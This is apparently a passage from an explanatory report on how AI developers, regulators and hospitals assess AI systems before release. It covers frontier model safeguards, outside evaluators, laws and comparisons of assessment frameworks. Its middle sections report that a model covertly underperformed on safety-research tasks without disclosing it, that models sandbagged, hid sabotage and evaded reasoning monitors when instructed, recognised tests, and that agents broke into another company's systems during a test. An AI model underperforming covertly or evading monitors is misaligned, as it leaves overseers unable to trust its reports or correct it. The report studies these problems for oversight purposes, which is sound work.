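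If dangerous requests are rare, most of what such a filter flags will be harmless, as with the ward alarms. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Only about one in a hundred flagged requests will be dangerous. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model then makes sense, because most of the people affected have done nothing wrong and still get an answer.

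The release lasted three days. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that every customer lost access because the company had no reliable way to apply the order more narrowly. The models returned after 19 days with new safeguards and changes to access.

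The government had in effect overruled a release decision by using export-control law, which governs who may obtain a technology. That law is a poor substitute for a safety review, because an American criminal is no safer a user than a French hospital, yet the order was aimed only at foreigners.

On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had itself paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next generation by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay. These decisions are better evidence of restraint than a published principle because the company gave something up to make them, but the same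 executives can end the pause when they choose.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

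Astra scored 100% on a standard test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a second test from more recent flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also assessed Astra on well-protected software, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

The Critical rating required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, and it didn't restart its largest training run until 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was partly writing the standard while applying it. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Two weeks later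 it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under that framework, and it released the model on 3 September.

For misuse, OpenAI relied on several layers. It trained the model to refuse, added filters and monitoring of accounts, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. In tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past this layer with probability

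1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59.

The other layers have to stop that person, so a board needs to know how often all of them fail together, which the refusal rate alone doesn't measure.

To test for misaligned behaviour, OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of one set of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had based the tests on the July incident, so the result is good evidence that the company had fixed a known problem but weaker evidence about problems it had not yet seen.

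OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded, and it could sometimes hide sabotage too. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor when it hadn't been told to break them.

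Two months later, the company had evidence that the behaviour occurred without such instructions. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when staff presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matched tasks as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and the monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. Even so, a board that had accepted weaker monitoring because the model behaved well would have had reason to reconsider its decision.

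OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, also with a Critical rating. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute thinks this supports the Critical rating. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but the runs didn't test whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a customer from using them for such an attack.

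### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, in the form of an assurance case, that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch some of the harm if there were any.

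The best guess in METR's *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic’s Risk Report* (October 2026) was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that METR saw, but that Anthropic left out of the public version, made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

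Like any safety case based on what a model can't do, this one has to be made again for each more capable model. Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November, less than three weeks after METR's review of the older models.

The review also shows why access to more than the public report is useful. Someone who read only that report could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and still thought its monitoring was better than it was.

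### Models that recognise tests

All these test results are less reliable if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

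Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it recognises as tests, but misbehaves in 4% of all others. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If the next version recognises three quarters of them, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer may then report an improvement, although customers will still see misbehaviour in 4% of tasks.

OpenAI found fewer improper actions from GPT-6.2 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, according to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The model may really be better behaved. Signs that it recognised a test don't prove that it changed its behaviour, but the two findings need to be read together. A board could ask for separate rates of misbehaviour for tasks where the model showed signs of suspicion and tasks where it didn't. It could also ask for results from monitoring real use, where there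 is no test to recognise.

### Time, access and independence for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could correct some of these weaknesses, but their input often comes late. OpenAI publicly confirmed Astra's Critical rating two days before releasing the model. METR published its review of Anthropic's report more than four months after the release of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covered. Tests can also change after the release decision. On 22 September, less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations.

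Anthropic's policy sets out more detailed terms for outside review than the other two companies' documents. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment in public. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But the policy requires a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic usually judges whether a report meets those two conditions.

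More recently, the company has begun working with evaluators embedded in its offices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes their access as "employee-like". This could solve much of the problem with time, because the evaluators can start before a model is finished. But it may make independence harder, because people who work beside a team every day can come to share its assumptions. Similarly, Stanford's ethics reviewers may find it awkward to reject a tool they have helped to improve. Rotating the evaluators and letting them publish without the company's approval would help keep them independent.

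### What governments can require

The EU has the closest thing in law to a go/no-go rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company must define in advance which large-scale risks it would accept. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

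The company makes this judgement itself and reports to the European Commission, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from those for high-risk systems. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that calls an obviously dangerous model acceptable therefore takes a legal risk, but the Commission may only be able to act once people are using the model.

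California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot block a release. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) support this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

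The study names the level of detail in companies' frameworks as one of California's main choices. This detail matters because, if the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. For example, an inspector could check whether the board and Trust approved an Anthropic report, but would struggle to show that Google had used the wrong "governance function".

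Britain has a respected testing institute but no law specifically on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independent checks of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee recommended closing them and suggested that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. It wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The recommendations are not yet binding, and the committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China.

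The US government has mostly asked for cooperation. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Representative Don Beyer's objection that companies can still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would share its voluntary framework for vetting models only with selected companies. Some secrecy about tests is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but if the whole framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what requirements a vetted model had to meet.

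Developers have also discussed common standards among themselves. Anthropic's policy suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review safety arguments by voluntary agreement, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a shared way to rate methods of defeating safeguards. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A standards body would have to settle that disagreement before it could enforce a limit.

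### Developers' judgement or an outside veto

Developers know their models best because they have the training records and logs, and they can change a filter in hours. They have also sometimes delayed a model against their own interests. An outside authority with a veto could be slow, and delay isn't always the safe choice, since the organisations that received Mythos Preview were using it to find and fix flaws. The authority could also use its power clumsily, as with the order against Fable 5, which cut off access for every customer for 19 days.

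However, most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers and had no say in the release. The developer collects the revenue but would bear only a fraction of the damage. Competition adds to the pressure to release, as Anthropic recognises. Its policy states that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. If such a rule applied to every developer, none could justify a risky release by pointing to a competitor's.

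Anthropic's policy calls for sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a rule that applied only to models past a dangerous threshold would exempt nearly all of those developers. Sceptics may suspect that large companies favour rules that they already follow and smaller companies can't afford, but both points count against this.

The harder problem is deciding who bears the burden of proof. METR thought the risk was probably low but couldn't confidently rule out misalignment. On that evidence, a regulator would have had to block the models if the rule required proof of safety, and allow them if it required proof of danger. Giving the decision to an outsider doesn't settle which standard to use. The hospital could reasonably put the burden on the supplier of the ward software, since the nurses could carry on as before. With general-purpose models, refusing one company may lead people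 to use a less careful competitor's product, unless the rule covers that product too.

A limited veto would meet several of these objections. A public body could be allowed to delay a release for, say, 30 days when the developer or a government tester finds that the model has reached the highest threshold. It would have to publish its reasons and could extend the delay only if it identified a specific unresolved risk. Most releases wouldn't be subject to the veto, though GPT-6 Astra would have been. Thirty days is also shorter than the six-week delay Anthropic chose for its next model. The veto wouldn't control models from countries outside the scheme, especially if their developers let anyone download them, but it would give outsiders time to examine the evidence before a release that can't easily be undone.

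### Review before internal use

A release review comes too late to prevent some harms. In the July incident, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Employees may also use a new model for months before the public does, sometimes with fewer restrictions and with access to the code for its successor.

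OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. It also monitors training and use, which in August it estimated took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It aimed at the time to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore have continued for an hour even if everyone met these targets. In September, OpenAI described monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically, which is a clear improvement because the system works faster than people can read.

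The other companies' rules are narrower in some respects. Google requires a review before "high-risk" internal use of models that pass its thresholds for misalignment or AI research, but for misuse it requires one only before outside release. Anthropic also has an internal review process, but its policy allows up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so the model can already be in use when the analysis is published.

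*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for automated research. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true, but the policy requires Anthropic to seek outside review when a particular model crosses the threshold, so it's unclear whether a company-wide finding also triggers that requirement.

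Anthropic has since introduced a waiting period, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Two weeks is enough to run tests that are already prepared, but it is less than half the time that Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers to comment on a risk report. Embedded evaluators could finish in time only if they started during training.

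Outside rules are beginning to cover the period before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code's rule on acceptable risk applies to development and use as well as release. The British committee listed controls on internal deployment among the ten gaps it identified.

An internal review can be shorter than a release review because it covers a specific use. It should establish which systems the model can reach, who can stop it at night, and whether the model will help produce the evidence about its own safety. Models already do this. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors that people missed, but the board shouldn't count it as an independent opinion.

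## How the frameworks are compared and whether they work

A hospital that wants to follow a published assessment framework has dozens to choose from. Researchers can compare them in four ways:

| Comparison | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties covered | Match each framework's properties to a common list | Omissions, such as having no questions about appeals | Whether the questions are any good |
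| Steps of the process | Set one framework's steps beside another's | Missing steps, such as no check on residual risk | Whether people carry out the steps well |
| Scores on a rubric | Rate each framework on a scale the researchers wrote | Which frameworks suit the purpose behind the scale | Which framework is best for another purpose |
| Several frameworks on one system | Have teams assess the same system by different methods | Whether the choice of framework changes the result | Which result is right, unless someone knows the system's faults |

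The main published comparisons, including Schmitz and colleagues' study of how twelve frameworks combine risks, are of the first three kinds. Researchers can do these using only the frameworks' documents.

### Matching properties and steps

In November 2022, Xia, Lu and colleagues searched for frameworks that organisations were using in practice and found 16, nine of them from government agencies (*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, 2023). Eleven stated the principles behind them, which the researchers matched to Australia's eight AI ethics principles. All eleven covered human values and wellbeing, ten covered fairness, and only five covered contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision that affects them.

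The steps had larger gaps. Only two of the 16 frameworks covered the risks that remain after safeguards or that the safeguards create, and both did so briefly. On a ward, for example, if the software withholds its score when laboratory results are too old, someone should ask what nurses will do without it. Only one framework, from the Dutch government, specified who should answer the questions at each stage. The 13 frameworks with a definite procedure all relied on questionnaires, so their results depended heavily on the judgement of whoever filled them in. Some of these frameworks have changed since 2022, so the counts are now mainly of historical interest.

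A more recent study, *A Landscape of Trustworthy AI Frameworks and Metrics* (Hatcher, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026), sorts eight frameworks and 138 metrics from publications of 2020 to 2025 under NIST's seven characteristics. A team that already uses NIST's list can look up possible metrics in the study's spreadsheet. But a good score on a metric listed under "safe" doesn't show that a system is safe. Metrics of usefulness, such as whether an alarm gives nurses new information, also have no obvious place on NIST's list.

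Publishers of frameworks produce similar tables, called crosswalks. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches Singapore's AI Verify framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. For example, it pairs the standard's clauses on staff roles and reporting concerns with four AI Verify items. A company that uses both can avoid looking for the same document twice, but meeting one set of requirements doesn't necessarily mean meeting the other, because clauses on the same topic may require different things.

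*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of five developers of general-purpose models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with international standards for risk management. Under the standards, an organisation searches widely for risks, but the developers mostly start from a fixed list of catastrophes. The standards also define risk criteria by the likelihood and severity of harm. The developers use capability thresholds, which often leave unclear how a test result translates into a chance of harm.

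Aviation has a much more definite criterion than AI developers' frameworks do, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without a similar limit for AI, nobody can tell whether a developer's threshold for cyberattacks allows more risk than its threshold for biological weapons.

The developers were ahead of the standards in other respects. Some used quick tests for early signs of danger to trigger deeper ones, and some had channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards don't explicitly cover. The study used the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs. It also compared only what the companies had published, and a company may do more than its framework describes or less than it promises.

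### Scores that depend on the rubric

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, screened about 19,000 records and kept 13 frameworks for auditing or assuring AI. They used 22 yes-or-no questions to rate each framework from 0 to 5 for governance, operations and audit. A framework earned credit only if it supplied what it recommended, so a risk register template could count, but advice to keep a register did not.

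| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Z-Inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| capAI, for the EU's AI Act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| TAIP, the researchers' own | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only TAIP reached level 4, the researchers' target, on all three, and no framework reached level 5. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the scale and that it could favour their own framework. They offer their strict scoring rules as a safeguard, but these limit favouritism only in the scoring, not in the choice of what to reward. Level 4 requires continuous, automated evidence, which is what they had set out to provide.

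NIST's framework does much better on another rubric. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) rated ten instruments, including laws, standards and a benchmark, as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. They rated NIST's framework "strong" on measurement and on coverage of a system's whole life, but "none" on market signalling, because it gives buyers no mark to help them recognise a better product. Five other instruments got the same rating on market signalling. The paper argues for certification, which would provide such a mark.

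Both teams therefore found that the field lacked what they were proposing. This may not be bias, since people often propose what they have found missing. Still, a hospital should read the scoring rubric before it looks at the ranking. A hospital whose doctors and nurses review a single product by discussing it has little reason to care that Z-Inspection scored poorly for automation.

A high score on the rubric also doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. Lupo and colleagues demonstrate TAIP on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Automated attacks succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the score for user interaction was 0.77, below its limit of 0.80. But the overall score was 81.8%, above the limit of 80%, so the result was "Green with Exceptions". The failure stays on the record and triggers mandatory repairs, which is better than using a plain average, but a board that looks only at the colour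 would see a pass.

### AI Verify and Z-Inspection

AI Verify comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It combines process checks with technical tests. The online version of the *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 process checks under 11 principles, including 17 on safety but only one on explainability. Each check consists of an outcome, a step towards it, and the evidence the company should have. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and can add an explanation.

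The full text of the *AI Verify Testing Framework* includes a repeatability check, in which the company runs the same input several times and confirms that the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts. The hospital might enter one patient's readings twenty times and get risk scores between 30% and 34%. If it accepts a spread of five percentage points, it answers "yes". Another hospital could accept a spread of twenty points and also answer "yes".

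Many other checks require only a document. For example, a company with a written policy on communicating with consumers can answer "yes" to the first check on transparency, even if its staff don't follow it.

For conventional models, a software toolkit tests fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes this as black-box testing, in which the company loads its model and test data and the toolkit examines the outputs without analysing the model's internal workings. For applications that use language models, AI Verify Foundation (2024) lists benchmarks and automated red-teaming. The foundation extended the process checks to generative AI in May 2025.

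The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the toolkit doesn't give a pass or fail result because it doesn't define ethical standards. A report on the ward software could show the ten-point gap between groups A and B, but the hospital would have to decide whether that gap was acceptable.

Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, relies more on expert discussion. The organisers first check for conflicts of interest, recruit specialists from fields such as medicine, law, ethics and computer science, and agree on what to examine. The team then works through realistic scenarios of people using the system, identifies ethical and technical problems, and relates them to the EU expert group's seven requirements. Finally, it discusses conflicts between values and makes recommendations to the system's owner.

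One of its early cases was software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. In a randomised trial, the alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests. An expert team can consider several possible problems together, such as whether dispatchers trust an alert that comes without an explanation and whether the software works as well for callers with a foreign accent, but a team with different specialists might notice different problems.

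### Five frameworks side by side

| | ALTAI | NIST | Fraunhofer catalogue | AI Verify | Z-Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The organisation's own staff, from several departments | The organisation, or anyone it appoints | An assessor inside or outside the developer | The owner, its compliance staff or an outside auditor | Specialists from several fields |
| Evidence | Answers to 135 yes-or-no questions | Measurements the organisation chooses and documents | Documents and tests for each kind of risk | Documents for each check, plus technical tests | Documents, research and discussion of scenarios |
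| Fixed thresholds | None | None | None; they depend on the application | None; the owner sets limits | None |
| Overall result | A chart of results by requirement | None | A reasoned judgement, which one unacceptable risk makes unfavourable | A report without a pass mark | Problems and recommendations |
| Power to stop release | None | None, though it advises making a go/no-go decision | None | None | None |

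None of the five frameworks gives an assessor the power to stop a release, so that power must come from a law, a contract or the organisation's own rules. The frameworks also let the people involved set the thresholds. If a supplier says it has completed AI Verify, the hospital learns very little until it sees the thresholds the supplier chose and the results.

The Fraunhofer catalogue comes closest to providing a verdict on a system, but it also has gaps. Its English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), divides each dimension into risk areas and derives criteria for each. Because it concentrates on risks specific to AI, it omits code quality and hardware security. The ward software could therefore do well in every dimension and still lose alarms through an ordinary programming error.

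### Applying several frameworks to one system

Scher and colleagues concluded that the frameworks would have to be used on many different systems before anyone could tell whether their technical details were adequate. The clearest test would be to have several teams assess the same system, each using a different framework. A search found no published studies of this kind.

The frameworks could produce quite different results for the ward software. A team using ALTAI might record only that the hospital has a procedure for detecting bias. AI Verify could report the ten-point gap without assessing whether it is acceptable. A Fraunhofer assessor would probably reject the gap as avoidable. A Z-Inspection team might find out why nurses on one ward record vital signs less often.

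This would show that the framework matters, but not which team did best. To measure that, the organisers could plant faults, as in a security test, and count how many each team found and how many days it took. A hospital could then decide whether the more expensive method was worth the money.

### Whether different assessors agree

If one competent team passes the software and another rejects it under the same framework, the decision depends partly on who did the assessment. Researchers have measured agreement on several parts of an assessment, but the simple percentage they often report can be misleading. Suppose two assessors each mark 90% of the criteria as met, completely at random. They will still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

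κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If the two assessors agree on 85% of the criteria, κ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement tends to be high when assessors answer narrow questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system for payments by AI agents, eight people rated threats on 21 factors, and the researchers converted the ratings into broad severity bands. Any two raters' bands matched about 92% of the time, not corrected for chance. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers scored published evaluation reports and gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases, or 85%.

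Judging whether a safeguard really exists is harder. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases and were one level apart in another 11. Many of their disagreements concerned safeguards that existed on paper, such as a vulnerability scan that was documented but not enforced by the software. A one-level difference can decide whether a system is released if the limit lies between the two ratings.

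Small differences in individual ratings can also add up to a different overall result. *AgentStripes* (2026) presents a maturity model for AI agents, in which a panel of judges rates many capabilities and the agent receives an overall level. In 22 comparisons, both the panel and the file of evidence changed. Where both panels gave a rating, the ratings matched 84% of the time, but the overall level matched in only 11 of the 22. In more than half of all the differences, one panel had rated a capability that the other left unassessed.

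When only the panel changed, the overall level matched in all eight repeats. By the reasoning used earlier for rare failures, this result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 31%. Still, the contrast suggests that collecting the evidence may cause more disagreement than judging it. A hospital checking its own process should have a second team collect the evidence again, because rereading the first team's folder could miss the problem.

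Evaluators sometimes disagree because their values differ. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, partly because they had different views of what, if anything, AI should do in mental-health care. Clearer instructions may not settle that kind of disagreement, and averaging the ratings would hide it, so a board would learn more from reading the conflicting opinions than from seeing an average.

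These studies cover either maturity ratings or parts of an assessment. None of them had independent teams fully review the same system and decide whether to release it, so they can't show how often two review boards would make the same decision.

### Whether systems that pass cause less harm

Even perfect agreement between assessors wouldn't show that an assessment protects anyone, because they can make the same mistake. To find out whether it does, researchers have to follow systems after release. Xia, Hatcher, Ziosi, Lupo and their colleagues did not do this in their comparisons of frameworks.

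*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tries out a prototype assessment method on real systems. The method is designed for assessors outside the project team. They interview people in different roles, from leaders to users, and collect data, code and documents. They then rate each part of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for what it produced. The system gets one of four grades, including one for cases where the assessors had too little access to judge, so a developer can't get a clean report by withholding information.

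The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed 11 people about them. They found that the company's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI. One of its designers said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". An early review might have saved the company a lot of work, but the researchers couldn't test this because the company had already abandoned the tool when they examined it.

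Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method and mostly considered it sound. Three thought that problems such as inconsistent judgement between assessors could lead to errors. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

This is encouraging evidence that the method can find problems, but the researchers were testing their own design. They also collected no data on how the two systems performed, so they barely tested the half of the method that concerns results. They describe their evidence as exploratory, and they report neither a test of agreement between assessors nor data on harm. That is still more evidence than most tools offer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable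 or effective.

Singapore has tried outside testing on a larger scale. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot, launched in February 2025, that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or intended for use. The firms had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model, and run technical tests rather than only check paperwork.

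The pilot led to 17 published case studies, which is good evidence that outsiders can test working applications. Its aims were to develop testing norms, a market for assurance and better testing tools. The ground rules didn't require two firms to test the same application or anyone to count harmful incidents afterwards, so the pilot wasn't designed to show whether testing reduces harm.

Testing properly whether the method works would be difficult. Researchers can't compare systems that pass with systems that fail, because a system that a board rejects never reaches patients and so has no record of harm. Kim and colleagues suggest a randomised study lasting several years, in which some organisations use the method and others carry on as usual.

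Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 20% of systems cause a serious incident within a year under existing practices, and the assessment halves that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/0.1² ≈ 196

systems in each group. No hospital has that many, but a national health service might. A smaller study could count more frequent events, such as faults that staff find in the first three months. Hospitals with too few reviewers could also draw lots to decide which low-risk tools to review first, and compare those tools with the ones still waiting.

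### Paperwork and false confidence

Critics worry that an assessment can make matters worse if staff fill in the forms and everyone becomes less careful while the danger remains. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The vulnerability scan that existed only in the documentation shows how it could also happen with AI, and accepting a written policy as evidence in a questionnaire makes it easier. Kim and colleagues also warn that organisations may use assessments for show.

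Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that companies tend to treat minimum requirements as the goal. A system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's high-risk rules and NIST's framework without measurably benefiting anyone. This criticism of the requirements is fair, although a harmless but useless product is a smaller problem than a dangerous one.

Paperwork can be useful, since without a log the hospital couldn't work out why the software missed a patient. The hospital can tell useful reviews from empty ones simply by recording what each review changed. If thirty reviews in a row change nothing, it should find out whether all thirty products were excellent or the reviews were a waste of time.

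Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify AI systems. They argue that buyers can't distinguish a careful supplier from one that merely makes the same promises, so the careful supplier gets little reward for its extra work. Publishing more information may not help, because an honest supplier would give critics a list of its weaknesses and a secretive competitor would not. Under their proposal, a supplier could earn a basic certificate with evidence that many responsible companies already have, and a higher one by showing that people benefit from its product.

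One objection is that few companies are ready for certification. The proposal partly addresses this by starting with existing evidence. Another objection is that binding law would be more legitimate than a voluntary scheme. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that certification can operate while lawmakers catch up. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data, which spread because business buyers began to require it. Hospitals could likewise require certification for clinical software, especially if they bought it together.

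SOC 2 shows that a voluntary scheme can spread, but not that certified AI would cause less harm. Independent auditors are also only a partial safeguard. New York City's hiring law requires them, but employers still have a lot of control over whose data the audits use. A certifier that depends on developers for income may also hesitate to fail them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore call for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results.

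Shared metrics would make those results easier to compare. McCormack and Bendechache call for agreed metrics and benchmarks for each use, with regulators in each sector overseeing them. For deterioration alarms, a health regulator could define deterioration and require every supplier to report sensitivity, false alarms per shift and detection rates for different groups of patients. A hospital could then compare two products. Suppliers might, however, concentrate on whatever the regulator measures, such as transfers to intensive care, and neglect patients who get worse without being transferred.

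Lupo and colleagues propose continuous reassessment because occasional audits can't keep up with AI agents that may exist for only a few seconds. Their method collects evidence automatically and recalculates the result on a schedule or after a change. The hospital could check every hour that laboratory results were arriving on time, which would catch a broken feed long before the next annual review. But Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on sound tests. If no test counted nurses' rounds, for example, a dashboard could stay green for months while nurses skipped them.

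Certifiers could answer many of the critics by publishing their own results. A certifier could have two of its teams assess the same system from scratch each year and report how often they reached the same decision. It could also report how many of its certified systems later caused serious incidents. Hospitals would have to tell the certifier about those incidents, including embarrassing ones, so a buyer could make reporting a condition of the contract from the start.
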